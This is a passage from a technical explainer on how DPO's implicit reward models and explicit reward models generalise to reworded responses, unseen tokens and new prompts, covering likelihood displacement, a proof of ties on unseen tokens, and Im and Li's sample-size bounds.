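| never | (0.1, 0.9) | −0.56 |

The explicit model now scores "sure" above "never", although it was trained on neither. This ranking depends entirely on where the network places the words. If the network placed "sure" at $(0.3,0.7)$ and "never" at $(0.6,0.4)$, the same step would change their scores by −0.28 and +0.14, and the model would wrongly rank "never" higher.

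### How longer responses can end up in the wrong order

With longer responses, the implicit model can rank two responses in the wrong order instead of tying them. In an extended version of the example, the chosen response is "yes, gladly" and the rejected one is "no, sorry", ignoring the commas. The model assigns probability 0.5 each to "gladly" and "happily" after "yes" or "sure", and 0.5 each to "sorry" and "unfortunately" after "no" or "never". The representations after "yes" and "sure" are identical to each other and have length 1, and the same holds for those after "no" and "never".

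The gradient step changes the unseen response "sure, happily" by −0.7 and "never, unfortunately" by +0.3. The first word of each contributes −0.2, as before. "Happily" has a coefficient of −0.5 with "gladly", which lowers the agreeing response by a further 0.5. "Unfortunately" has a coefficient of −0.5 with "sorry", but the formula subtracts the terms for the rejected response, so the refusal gains 0.5. Every other coefficient is zero because the remaining pairs of contexts have no likely words in common.

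One step of training in favour of agreement has thus lowered the score of a paraphrase of the agreeing answer and raised the score of a paraphrase of the refusal. Good representations make this worse, because the network represents "sure" the same way as "yes", and the lower score for "happily" after "yes" carries over in full to "happily" after "sure".

The example is extreme because the unseen responses share no words with the training pair and the synonyms are perfectly interchangeable. Real paraphrases usually keep some words, and the update on those words moves the reward in the right direction. Razin and colleagues also conclude from the general formula that an implicit model may penalise responses similar in meaning to the chosen one, and they observed such reversals in experiments with reworded responses.

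### Why a generative verifier behaves like the explicit model

A generative verifier also computes its score with the unembedding matrix, so one might expect it to be just as sensitive to wording. However, it only ever compares the tokens "Yes" and "No". Its score is the probability of "Yes" after an input $I$ that contains the prompt, the response and the question. Training uses a different loss from the other two types, with no direct comparison between the responses:

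$$-\ln\pi_\theta(\text{Yes}\mid I[x,y^+])-\ln\pi_\theta(\text{No}\mid I[x,y^-])$$

Write $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$, $\mathbf{h}^+$ and $\mathbf{h}^-$ for the representations of the inputs containing the unseen, chosen and rejected responses, and $\bar p$, $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the next-token probabilities after them. With fixed representations, Razin and colleagues obtain

$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{GV}}(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta\,\bar p(\text{Yes})\Big[\gamma^+\langle\bar{\mathbf{h}},\mathbf{h}^+\rangle+\gamma^-\langle\bar{\mathbf{h}},\mathbf{h}^-\rangle\Big]+O(\eta^2)$$

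$$\gamma^+=1-\bar p(\text{Yes})-p^+(\text{Yes})+\sum_v\bar p(v)p^+(v),\qquad\gamma^-=-\bar p(\text{No})-p^-(\text{Yes})+\sum_v\bar p(v)p^-(v)$$

These are token coefficients of the same kind as $\rho$. The first compares "Yes" with "Yes" and so lies between 0 and 2. The second compares "Yes" with "No" and lies between −2 and 1. The response's own words do not select either coefficient and affect the update only through $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$, which also determines $\bar p$. Two paraphrases with the same representation therefore receive the same change.

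The resemblance to the explicit model is closest when the verifier puts all its probability on "Yes" and "No". The formula then reduces to

$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{GV}}\approx 2\eta\,\bar p(\text{Yes})\,\bar p(\text{No})\Big[p^+(\text{No})\langle\bar{\mathbf{h}},\mathbf{h}^+\rangle-p^-(\text{Yes})\langle\bar{\mathbf{h}},\mathbf{h}^-\rangle\Big]$$

If all three verdicts are at 50%, this equals $\tfrac{\eta}{4}\langle\bar{\mathbf{h}},\mathbf{h}^+-\mathbf{h}^-\rangle$, which is the explicit update with a different constant. The verifier's score is then $\sigma(\langle\mathbf{U}_{\text{Yes}}-\mathbf{U}_{\text{No}},\bar{\mathbf{h}}\rangle)$, an explicit score mapped to the range from zero to one.

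The resemblance weakens if the verifier assigns high probability to other tokens, for instance because it tends to start its verdict with "The". The overlap can then make $\gamma^-$ positive, so training against a rejected response would raise the score of similar ones. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the sign can differ, but still expect the verifier to handle rewording better than an implicit model.

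### What changes when the representations can move

Reward-model training usually adjusts the whole network, so the representations move as well. *Unintentional Unalignment* gives a simplified account of what this adds to the implicit update. It treats each hidden representation as a set of free numbers that gradient descent can adjust directly. In the four-word example, the step would then also move the prompt's representation in the direction $\mathbf{U}_{\text{yes}}-\mathbf{U}_{\text{no}}$. In the units of the earlier table, each word $z$ would gain a further

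$$\langle\mathbf{U}_z,\;\mathbf{U}_{\text{yes}}-\mathbf{U}_{\text{no}}\rangle$$

minus an amount common to all the words. This can break the tie between "sure" and "never". If the row for "sure" is more like the row for "yes", and the row for "never" more like the row for "no", then "sure" pulls ahead. An implicit model that trains all its parameters therefore has a way to generalise to unseen words that the fixed-representation formula leaves out.

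In a real network, all representations depend on the same weights, so adjusting the representation of one text shifts those of others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on chat models that refuse harmless requests, accounts for this by using a general one-step formula from earlier work by Ren and Sutherland. The formula replaces the inner product of two representations with a matrix called the empirical neural tangent kernel. This matrix has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry measures how much raising one token's raw score in the training context changes another token's raw score in the new context.

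For a language model of the kind described here, the matrix works out as

$$\mathbf{K}=\langle\bar{\mathbf{h}},\mathbf{h}\rangle\,\mathbf{I}+\mathbf{U}\,\bar{\mathbf{J}}\,\mathbf{J}^\top\mathbf{U}^\top$$

where $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix, and $\bar{\mathbf{J}}$ and $\mathbf{J}$ record how the two representations respond to each weight in the rest of the network. With fixed representations only the first part remains, and pushing up one token's raw score leaves all the other raw scores alone. The second part links different tokens, so a push on "yes" can also move "sure".

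The explicit update also gains a term, $\eta g\,\mathbf{u}^\top\bar{\mathbf{J}}(\mathbf{J}^+-\mathbf{J}^-)^\top\mathbf{u}$, where $\mathbf{J}^+$ and $\mathbf{J}^-$ belong to the chosen and rejected responses. If $\mathbf{u}$ starts at zero, this term is zero at the first step and appears as $\mathbf{u}$ grows.

These extra parts have no simple interpretation in terms of meaning or wording, because $\mathbf{J}$ depends on the network's architecture and on all its current weights. The matrix is also very large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it has 10 billion entries for every pair of positions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* considers only the first token of each response and uses an approximation to avoid running out of GPU memory.

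Razin and colleagues defend the simpler formulas on the grounds that they predict what happens in practice. Their main experiments trained every parameter, and the implicit models still had trouble with rewording, as the formulas predicted. This is good evidence that the extra terms did not cancel the effect in those experiments, but it does not show how large the terms were.

### Likelihood displacement

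DPO can also lower the probability of the chosen response itself. *Unintentional Unalignment* calls this likelihood displacement, and defines it as occurring when the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses have both fallen. Both can fall because the loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses.

Displacement is different from ranking unseen responses badly. Suppose training lowers the chosen response's probability from 0.02 to 0.01 and the rejected one's from 0.03 to 0.003. With $\beta=0.1$, their rewards become about −0.07 and −0.23. The implicit reward model ranks the pair correctly even though the chosen response lost half its probability. In the four-word example, the chosen word gained probability, but the model still failed to separate the unseen words.

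With fixed representations and a single pair of one-word responses, displacement is impossible because the chosen word's log-probability changes in proportion to $1-p(y^+)+p(y^-)$, which is never negative. Ren and Sutherland had suggested a different cause, the squeezing effect, in which pushing down a rejected word sends most of the freed probability to words that were already likely. The four-word table shows this effect, since pushing down "no" alone would raise the log-probability of "yes" by 0.3 and of "sure" by 0.2, and leave "never" unchanged. But the simultaneous upward push on the chosen word more than offsets any loss, so squeezing cannot explain displacement in this setting.

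When training also changes the representation, the chosen word can become less likely. Suppose the representation is a single number, the rows of $\mathbf{U}$ are +1 for "yes", −1 for "no" and −2 for "never", and the representation starts at zero, which makes the three words equally likely. Training on "no" over "never" moves the representation in the direction $-1-(-2)=+1$. Up to a common factor, the raw scores change by +1 for "yes", −1 for "no" and −2 for "never". After subtracting the average of −2/3, the log-probabilities change by +5/3, −1/3 and −4/3. "No" has become more likely relative to "never", but its own probability has fallen, and only "yes" has become more likely overall.

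Razin and colleagues observed the same thing in real models trained on one prompt with one-word responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised those of "No" and "Never". Displacement can also be harmless. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the main gains went to variants such as lower-case "yes".

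For longer responses, the implicit update allows displacement even with fixed representations. If the "unseen" response is the chosen one itself, the sum over $y^+$ is the squared length of a gradient and so can't be negative. The sum over $y^-$ can still exceed it when the rejected response has similar representations, particularly if it is longer. Setting all the coefficients to one gives a simple measure of this risk, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

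$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y^+,y^-)=\Big\langle\sum_k\mathbf{h}_{x,y^+_{<k}},\;\sum_l\mathbf{h}_{x,y^-_{<l}}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k\mathbf{h}_{x,y^+_{<k}}\Big\|^2$$

To test it, Razin and colleagues sorted UltraFeedback pairs by this score and ran DPO separately on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. In every model, sets with higher scores led to larger falls in the chosen responses' log-probability. Pairs with the lowest scores led to increases. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

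They also showed that displacement can make a model refuse fewer unsafe prompts after training meant to make it refuse more. They sampled two responses per unsafe prompt from a chat model, labelled refusals as better than compliant answers, and trained the model on these pairs. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rates instead.

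## A proof that implicit rewards can fail on unseen tokens

The one-step formulas describe a single update, but training consists of hundreds or thousands. Razin and colleagues prove that, in one simplified setting, later updates never undo the harm done by earlier ones. An implicit reward model trained on one-word answers learns nothing about how to rank two words that were missing from those answers, however long it trains. An explicit reward model trained on the same data can rank the two words correctly if the network's representations suit the task.

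### The theorem

The theorem has four assumptions:

- Training changes only the vector $\mathbf{u}$ in the explicit model and only the unembedding matrix $\mathbf{U}$ in the implicit one.
- Every training response is one token long.
- Some choice of $\mathbf{u}$ ranks every training pair correctly, and so does some choice of $\mathbf{U}$.
- Gradient descent uses a learning rate $\eta<\frac{2}{B^2}\min\{1,1/\beta^2\}$, where $B$ is the length of the longest representation in the training set.

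The reference model is the implicit model before training. $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{U}$ can start from any values. The test set is any finite collection of pairs whose responses are single tokens that never occur as training responses. The test prompts can be from the training set or new.

Under these conditions:

- Both models fit the training data. Their losses tend to zero and their training accuracies reach 1.
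- The implicit model's test accuracy is exactly 0.5 after every step.
- From some step $t_0$ onwards, the explicit model correctly ranks every test pair that the max-margin separator $\mathbf{u}^*$ ranks correctly.

A token is unseen here if it never appears in the training responses, even if it appears in the prompts, because the loss contains only the probabilities of response tokens. "Yes" and "yes" are usually different tokens with separate rows in $\mathbf{U}$, so an implicit model trained to prefer "Yes" to "No" would still score "yes" and "no" equally.

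### Both models as logistic regression

The proof first rewrites both training problems as logistic regression, which fits a weighted sum of features to yes-or-no labels. For the explicit model this is immediate, since the difference between the two rewards is $\langle\mathbf{u},\phi_{\mathrm{EX}}\rangle$ with

$$\phi_{\mathrm{EX}}=\mathbf{h}_{x,y^+}-\mathbf{h}_{x,y^-}$$

The implicit model needs one more step. The log-probability of a token is its raw score minus the logarithm of the softmax total. Both one-token responses follow the same prompt, so they have the same total, and it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from the other. The reference model contributes the same expression with the starting matrix $\mathbf{U}(0)$. What remains is

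$$r_{\mathrm{IM}}(x,y^+)-r_{\mathrm{IM}}(x,y^-)=\langle\mathbf{U}-\mathbf{U}(0),\,\phi_{\mathrm{IM}}\rangle,\qquad\phi_{\mathrm{IM}}=\beta\,(\mathbf{e}_{y^+}-\mathbf{e}_{y^-})\,\mathbf{h}_x^\top$$

Logistic regression has a convex loss, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The learning-rate limit keeps the steps from overshooting, and it comes from the curvature of the loss, which is at most $B^2\max\{1,\beta^2\}$ for both models. Because the data can be fitted, the loss then tends to zero. A tied pair has a loss of exactly $\ln 2$ and a misranked pair has a higher one, so once the average loss over $n$ pairs is below $(\ln 2)/n$, every pair is ranked correctly.

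Both models therefore run the same algorithm on the same loss, and only their features differ. For a training pair and a test pair with prompt $\bar x$ and responses $\bar y^+$ and $\bar y^-$, the inner product of the implicit features is

$$\beta^2\,\langle\mathbf{e}_{y^+}-\mathbf{e}_{y^-},\;\mathbf{e}_{\bar y^+}-\mathbf{e}_{\bar y^-}\rangle\,\langle\mathbf{h}_x,\mathbf{h}_{\bar x}\rangle$$

If the pairs have no response token in common, the first factor is zero, so the inner product is zero even when the prompts are identical. The explicit features of the same two pairs can have a large inner product, because $\phi_{\mathrm{EX}}$ contains no token identities.

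### Why the unseen tokens tie

Each gradient step adds multiples of the training features to $\mathbf{U}$. The feature $\phi_{\mathrm{IM}}$ has only two nonzero rows, one for the chosen token and one for the rejected token, so the row of $\mathbf{U}$ for an unseen token never changes.

Making the chosen response more probable pushes down the rows of all the other tokens, but the rejected response produces an equal and opposite push from the same prompt, so the two cancel.

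After any prompt, training leaves the raw scores of two unseen tokens unchanged. It may change the softmax total a great deal, but that total is the same for both tokens, so their rewards are equal.

In the four-word example, suppose training on "yes" over "no" continues until the raw score of "yes" has risen by 2 and that of "no" has fallen by 2. The probability of "yes" then rises from 0.4 to about 0.874, while "sure" falls from 0.3 to about 0.089, "no" from 0.2 to about 0.008 and "never" from 0.1 to about 0.030. "Sure" and "never" each lose 70% of their probability, so "sure" is still three times as likely as "never", and with $\beta=0.1$ both have a reward of about −0.12.

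The accuracy of 0.5 comes entirely from these exact ties, each of which counts as half a point. A model that ranked pairs at random would also average 0.5, but its score would vary, usually between 0.43 and 0.57 on 200 pairs. The implicit model in the theorem scores exactly 0.5 on every such test set, and would score zero if ties counted as errors.

The ties also depend on subtracting the reference model's log-probability. Scoring by $\beta\ln\pi_\theta$ alone would rank unseen tokens by their probabilities before training. That order might be mostly right or mostly wrong, but training on one-token responses couldn't change it.

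This half of the theorem needs only the first two assumptions. The unseen rows remain unchanged at any learning rate, whether or not the model can fit the data, and for any loss that depends only on the difference between the two rewards. They also remain unchanged under Adam, the optimiser that Razin and colleagues use in their experiments, because Adam does not update a parameter whose gradient has always been zero.

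Weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at each step, would break the ties in favour of whichever unseen token the model originally gave a lower probability, regardless of the preferences in the data.

### Where the explicit model ends up

The explicit half of the theorem relies on Soudry and colleagues' result that gradient descent converges in direction to the max-margin separator. Their argument starts late in training, when every pair is already ordered correctly. A pair with reward difference $m$ then has a weight of about $e^{-m}$ in the gradient for $\mathbf{u}$, so a pair with a difference of 10 has about 22,000 times the weight of a pair with a difference of 20.

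As $\mathbf{u}$ grows, the pairs with the narrowest differences come to supply nearly all of the gradient. The direction of $\mathbf{u}$ thus becomes a positive combination of those pairs' features, and this is the condition that characterises the max-margin separator. In full,

$$\mathbf{u}(t)=\mathbf{u}^*\ln t+\boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$$

where the remainder $\boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The starting value of $\mathbf{u}$ is part of that remainder, so it eventually stops mattering.

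If $\mathbf{u}^*$ ranks a test pair correctly, then $\mathbf{u}(t)$ does too from some step onwards. The test set is finite, so we can take $t_0$ to be the latest of these steps.

The same argument works in reverse, although this isn't part of the theorem. If $\mathbf{u}^*$ ranks a test pair backwards, the explicit model will eventually rank it backwards too, and will keep doing so. Apart from pairs on which $\mathbf{u}^*$ ties, the explicit model's accuracy therefore ends up equal to that of $\mathbf{u}^*$. That could be 100%, or it could be 30%, which is lower than the implicit model's accuracy from ties.

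In the four-word example, where "yes" over "no" is the only training pair, $\mathbf{u}^*$ points in the same direction as a single gradient step from zero. If the network places "sure" and "never" so that this step ranks them incorrectly, further training on that pair won't correct the ranking.

Razin and colleagues checked whether real representations meet this condition, using the hand-written responses from one of their experiments, where the chosen responses agree with a statement and the rejected ones disagree. They computed $\mathbf{u}^*$ from the representations of the original responses, before any reward training, and applied it to reworded versions. It ranked all the reworded pairs correctly for instruction-tuned networks and about 97% of them for base networks. This strongly supports the condition on this task, but agreement and disagreement are easy to tell apart, so the check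 gives little idea of how $\mathbf{u}^*$ would do on answers that differ in, say, factual accuracy.

A large margin is a more general reason for optimism, but the standard bounds behind it don't apply to a test set made up entirely of unseen tokens. Vardi notes that these bounds link a large margin on the training data to good accuracy on new data. They assume that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data, which isn't true of such a test set.

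Soudry and colleagues' result also applies to the implicit model. The change $\mathbf{U}-\mathbf{U}(0)$ converges in direction to the max-margin matrix, which is the smallest matrix that separates the training pairs by a fixed amount. Its rows for unseen tokens are zero, because nonzero entries there would make the matrix larger without improving the fit. Gradient descent has the same bias in both models, and they generalise differently because their features differ.

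### How long $t_0$ can be

The theorem puts no limit on $t_0$. Suppose the only training pair has feature $(1,0)$ and an unseen pair has feature $(1,1)$. The separator $\mathbf{u}^*=(1,0)$ ranks the unseen pair correctly. But if $\mathbf{u}$ starts at $(0,-5)$, its first component has to grow past 5 before the model agrees, which takes about 150 steps with a learning rate of 1. From $(0,-10)$ it takes about 22,000. (From zero, a single step is enough.)

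Convergence is logarithmic, so halving the distance to the separator's direction requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Razin and colleagues' chat experiments stop after roughly 310 steps (five passes over 2,000 pairs in batches of 32).

The slow convergence also makes a rising held-out loss a poor reason to conclude that an explicit reward model is getting worse at ranking. If $\mathbf{u}^*$ ranks even one held-out pair backwards, the held-out loss must eventually rise without limit, because the model's confidence in its mistakes keeps growing. Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in an image classifier. Between 50 and 4,000 passes over the data, its held-out loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while its held-out error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

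### Longer responses

With longer training responses, the rows of unseen tokens can move. The first tokens of the two responses still share a context, so their pushes on an unseen row cancel. After the first token at which the responses differ, the contexts differ too, and the cancellation fails. For an unseen token $v$, one step changes the row by

$$\Delta\mathbf{U}_v=\eta\,g\,\beta\Big[\sum_{l}\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y^-_{<l})\,\mathbf{h}_{x,y^-_{<l}}-\sum_{l}\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y^+_{<l})\,\mathbf{h}_{x,y^+_{<l}}\Big]$$

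An unseen token's score rises in contexts like those of the rejected response and falls in contexts like those of the chosen one, in proportion to the token's probability in those responses' contexts. This is usually the wrong direction, because a token that had high probability in the middle of the chosen response is often a reasonable alternative to the one used, as "happily" was to "gladly" in the earlier example.

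So the exact tie holds only for short responses, and without it the implicit model's accuracy can fall below 0.5. The movement is tiny, though, for tokens that were unlikely in all the training contexts.

The proof also holds in one case with longer responses, when the two training responses are identical up to their last token, as with "The answer is yes" and "The answer is no". These responses share every context, so test pairs built the same way, with unseen last tokens, would still tie.

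Even this case is slightly idealised. Razin and colleagues' default text format ends each response with an end marker, and if the loss includes that marker, a one-word answer is two tokens long. The marker then has different contexts, since it follows "yes" in one response and "no" in the other. However, an unseen word has low probability where the end marker is likely, so the effect on that word's row should be small.

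Longer test responses also cause problems, even if the training responses were single tokens. After the first token, the two test responses have different contexts, so their softmax totals differ and no longer cancel. Two responses made entirely of unseen tokens can then get different rewards. The difference depends on how much training has raised or lowered the total in each context, which has no clear connection with the quality of the responses.

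### Pairs with one familiar token

The theorem doesn't cover test pairs in which one token is familiar. Under its other assumptions, the reward difference between an unseen token $v$ and a seen token $s$ is

$$r_{\mathrm{IM}}(\bar x,v)-r_{\mathrm{IM}}(\bar x,s)=-\beta\,\langle\mathbf{U}_s-\mathbf{U}_s(0),\,\mathbf{h}_{\bar x}\rangle$$

The ranking depends only on what the model learned about $s$. If $s$ was always rejected in training and the prompts have similar representations, the unseen token ranks above $s$. In the four-word example, the implicit model correctly ranks "sure" above "no" and "yes" above "never".

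A familiar token can also make the model misrank responses. Two of the four rejected responses in Razin and colleagues' hand-written set start with "My judgement", while the chosen ones start with "A" or "In". Training therefore lowers the implicit reward for opening with "My", which counts against the reworded chosen responses because they start with "My response would be". The reworded rejected responses start with "I", which opens none of the training responses. Any failure on this test could therefore come partly from the lower reward for "My" as well as from unseen words.

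### Moving representations

If training also changes the representations, the rows of unseen tokens still get no gradient from one-token responses (unless the network also uses $\mathbf{U}$ to read its input). The prompt's representation moves, however, and the reward difference between two unseen tokens becomes

$$\beta\,\big\langle\mathbf{U}_{\bar y^+}(0)-\mathbf{U}_{\bar y^-}(0),\;\mathbf{h}_{\bar x}(t)-\mathbf{h}_{\bar x}(0)\big\rangle$$

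The implicit model can then learn about unseen tokens only through the prompt's representation moving towards one original row and away from the other. As in the one-step analysis, this movement breaks the tie correctly if words with related meanings have similar rows.

It can also backfire when the chosen and rejected words are close in meaning, because the difference between their rows may have little to do with what they have in common. In the displacement experiments, for example, training on "No" over "Never" raised the probability of "Yes". In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues report the same kind of shift in networks that had not had the usual fine-tuning on the preferred answers, and with a different preference loss.

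The guarantee for explicit reward models may fail when training departs from the theorem's assumptions. If the representations change during training, there is no longer a single $\mathbf{u}^*$ to converge to. The optimiser also matters. Soudry and colleagues found that momentum and random batches lead to the same separator, but Adam doesn't. On a small artificial dataset, Adam had still not reached it after two million passes. An explicit reward model trained with Adam may still rank unseen tokens correctly, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

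### What a small dataset changes

A small dataset makes the third assumption easier to satisfy. If the difference vectors of the training pairs are linearly independent, some $\mathbf{u}$ gives every pair a reward difference of exactly 1. Linear independence is plausible for 1,000 pairs in a network with $D=2{,}000$, but impossible for 100,000. Large datasets are also more likely to contain the same pair with opposite labels, which no reward model can fit. If the explicit model can't fit the data, its guarantee no longer holds, but the implicit model's ties remain.

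A small dataset also covers fewer tokens. With one-token responses, 80 pairs can contain at most 160 different response tokens, or 0.16% of a vocabulary of 100,000, and 2,000 pairs can cover at most 4%. But the variety of the responses matters more than the number of pairs. A million pairs that all prefer "yes" to "no" would still give "sure" and "never" equal rewards.

The theorem's exact conclusion will almost never apply to ordinary chat data, because a long English test response with none of the tokens seen in training would be very rare. If 2,000 training pairs have responses of 200 tokens each, they contain 800,000 response tokens, which will include nearly every common English word, the punctuation and the usual word endings.

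Even when a token appears in the training data, the model may learn little that is useful about it. Words like "the" appear in both chosen and rejected responses, so the gradient updates to their rows largely cancel. The words that distinguish a good answer from a bad one are often rarer, and a small dataset may contain them once or not at all. This argument is based on the form of the update, not on measurements, so how much the effect contributes to the gap on real data is an open question.

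The training data must also cover the contexts, because with fixed representations every change to $\mathbf{U}$ is built from the representations of the training contexts. In the one-token setting, 80 prompts span at most 80 of the 2,000 dimensions. If a new prompt's representation were at right angles to all of them, every response token would keep its old probability, so even "yes" and "no" would get the same implicit reward. The explicit model has a similar limit, because $\mathbf{u}$ can move only within the span of the 80 difference vectors. But a new word doesn't by itself put a response outside that span, since the network may represent it much like a word from the training set.

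## Other theorems on unseen prompts and sample size

An implicit reward model that has learned nothing about a new word may still rank familiar words correctly after a new prompt. Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, proved that this happens when the prompts fall into well-separated groups and each group has enough training examples. They studied how much preference data DPO needs to learn many human values at once, such as risk aversion or agreeableness.

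The motivating example comes from Anthropic's persona dataset, which contains statements that fit or contradict a given trait or opinion. Each prompt asks whether the model would say one of these statements. A model that is learning to be risk-averse should respond positively to a statement about playing it safe and negatively to one about enjoying large risks. The test statement might be about wanting stable, low-risk investments. This prompt does not appear in the training data, but both possible answers do.

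### The data and the training process

The theorem covers $K$ values, each with two clusters of prompts: one for statements that fit the value and one for statements that contradict it. Every prompt in a cluster has the same chosen response and the same rejected response, each a single token. A prompt about value $i$ has the hidden representation

$$\mathbf{h}=\mathbf{b}\pm\mathbf{c}_i+\text{noise}$$

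The vector $\mathbf{b}$ is common to all prompts. The unit vector $\mathbf{c}_i$ corresponds to the value, with a plus sign for statements that fit the value and a minus sign for statements that contradict it. The value vectors are orthogonal to one another and to $\mathbf{b}$. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation $v$ in each of the $D$ dimensions. The training set contains $Q$ prompts from each cluster, so it has $N=2KQ$ preference pairs.

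Training changes only the unembedding matrix $\mathbf{U}$, as in Razin and colleagues' theorem on unseen tokens. Im and Li treat gradient descent as a continuous process, which approximates many small steps. Let $m_j$ be the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's reward for pair $j$. Then

$$\tau\,\frac{dm_j}{dt}=\frac{\beta^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(-m_i)\,\big\langle\mathbf{e}_{y_i^+}-\mathbf{e}_{y_i^-},\;\mathbf{e}_{y_j^+}-\mathbf{e}_{y_j^-}\big\rangle\,\langle\mathbf{h}_i,\mathbf{h}_j\rangle$$

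where $\tau$ is an inverse learning rate. The first inner product compares the responses of the two pairs. It is 2 if they have the same chosen token and the same rejected token, −2 if the two tokens swap roles, and 0 if the pairs have no token in common. (A single token in common gives 1 or −1.) The second inner product compares the prompts.

Suppose "Yes" and "No" swap roles between the two clusters of a value, and $\mathbf{b}$ has length 0.5. Without noise, two prompts from the same cluster have an inner product of 1.25, and two from opposite clusters have −0.75. A training pair from the same cluster raises $m_j$ by $2\times1.25=2.5$ units, and one from the opposite cluster raises it by $(-2)\times(-0.75)=1.5$ units. Learning to say "No" to large risks therefore also helps the model say "Yes" to caution. A new prompt from either cluster has nearly these inner products with the training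 prompts, so its reward difference grows at nearly the same rate.

Each value supplies only $1/K$ of the training pairs. If the values have no response tokens in common, every reward difference initially grows at a rate of about $\beta^2/(K\tau)$, so learning takes longer with more values. The theorem allows for noise and some overlap, and bounds the growth rate between one eighth and five times this rate.

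The guarantee applies at time $K\tau\ln 3/(5\beta^2)$, when the reward differences of the training pairs lie between about 0.03 and 1.1. By then the model ranks every training pair correctly, but the loss is still a sizeable fraction of its starting value. Stopping this early simplifies the proof because the weight $\sigma(-m_i)$ stays between 1/4 and 1/2 while $m_i$ is between 0 and $\ln 3$, so no pair dominates the gradient. Soudry and colleagues' result about the max-margin separator applies to a much later stage of training.

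### How much data the bound requires

For $Q\ge40$, and under some further conditions, Im and Li prove that the share of new pairs that the implicit model misranks is at most

$$2KQ^2e^{-Q/45}$$

With ten values and $Q=500$, this bound is about 75, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound drops below 1 at around $Q=730$, reaches 5% at about 880 and is under 0.5% at 1,000. Im and Li say that ten values require more than 875 samples per value for near-zero error. But $Q$ counts samples per cluster and each value has two clusters, so their figure corresponds to about 1,750 pairs per value.

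Adding values requires few extra samples per cluster, because the exponential soon outweighs the factor $K$. Going from 10 values to 1,000 while keeping the bound at 5% raises the required $Q$ only from about 880 to about 1,110, but the whole dataset grows from about 17,600 pairs to 2.2 million. Im and Li call this a scaling law, in which the samples needed per value grow with the logarithm of the number of values. However, an upper bound on the error can show only that this much data is enough, not that less would fail.

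The specific numbers deserve little trust. The bound holds only with a certain probability, since an unlucky training set can mislead any model, and the theorem puts that probability at no less than

$$1-8KQ^{9/4}\exp\!\Big(-\min\Big\{\tfrac{c\sqrt{Q}}{5},\,\tfrac{Q^{3/4}}{256}\Big\}\Big)$$

for some fixed positive constant $c$. With $K=10$ and $Q=875$, this expression is below minus 100 million, so it guarantees nothing. $Q$ would have to exceed 160,000 before it could become positive. For very large $K$, the term with $\sqrt{Q}$ also makes $Q$ grow with the *square* of the logarithm. This is the simplified version of the theorem, and proofs of this kind rarely aim for tight constants. Still, the useful part is how the error bound depends on $K$ and $Q$, not the figure of 875.

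The conditions on the representations are also strict. The theorem requires $D\le5Q$ and $v\le1/(32\sqrt{Q})$, which together limit the average squared length of the noise to about 0.005. Im and Li measured real representations from Llama-3.1-8B, scaled to an average length of 1, and found an average squared distance of 0.227 from the centre of a persona's cluster, which is more than 40 times the limit.

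Im and Li also report a high cosine similarity between the representations of different personas, which they take as evidence for the common vector $\mathbf{b}$. But the theorem limits the length of $\mathbf{b}$ to at most 0.5, which limits the cosine similarity between the centres of two clusters for different values to at most 0.2. Their measurements support the assumption of right angles better, because the similarity between personas fell close to zero once they subtracted the common part.

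The theorem also limits how often a token may recur among the responses, and it requires each value to have a different pair of responses. A question like the one in the persona example would naturally have the same two answers for every value, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.

Experiments agreed better with the qualitative prediction. Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 randomly chosen personas and tested it on the 10% of statements they had held out. Reward differences grew more slowly when there were more personas, and followed a similar course on held-out and training statements. Both results held whether they trained only the last layer or the whole network.

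They trained two other networks in full and found that the test error rose with the number of personas. From one persona to eight, it rose from 0% to 5.6% for Mistral-7B and from 0% to 18.3% for Qwen3-8B. Some of this increase may reflect incomplete training, since Qwen's average reward difference on the *training* pairs also fell, from 0.65 to 0.23. The personas also changed from run to run, so the larger sets may have included harder ones.

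### Why new prompts are easier than new words

Im and Li's equation also produces the tie on unseen tokens, because the first inner product is zero for every training pair. Im and Li count a tie as an error, so such a test set would have a 100% error rate by their measure, but it has 50% accuracy in Razin and colleagues' theorem.

So the implicit model learns in the same way in both theorems, but the theorems test different things. Training on the persona data moves the row for "Yes" towards the representations of statements that fit a value and away from those that contradict it. The model therefore generalises to any new statement that the network represents in a similar way, but not to a word whose row never moved.

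Im and Li did not analyse an explicit reward model, so their theorem does not show which type of reward model would need fewer examples. The persona task could favour the implicit model. Suppose a network represented a prompt and response by adding one vector for the prompt to another for the response. The difference between the representations with "Yes" and "No" would then be the same after every prompt, so no vector $\mathbf{u}$ could score "Yes" higher after some prompts and "No" higher after others. The implicit model could still do so, because it multiplies a token's row by the prompt's representation. Real networks mix prompt and response in more complicated ways, but an explicit model can learn this task only if its representations reflect whether the answer suits the question.

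For longer responses, Im and Li derive an equation for each token's reward that uses the same quantities as Razin and colleagues' one-step formula, but they prove no guarantee. They also do not consider test data from a different distribution, such as a new subject.

### Why an explicit model might need fewer examples

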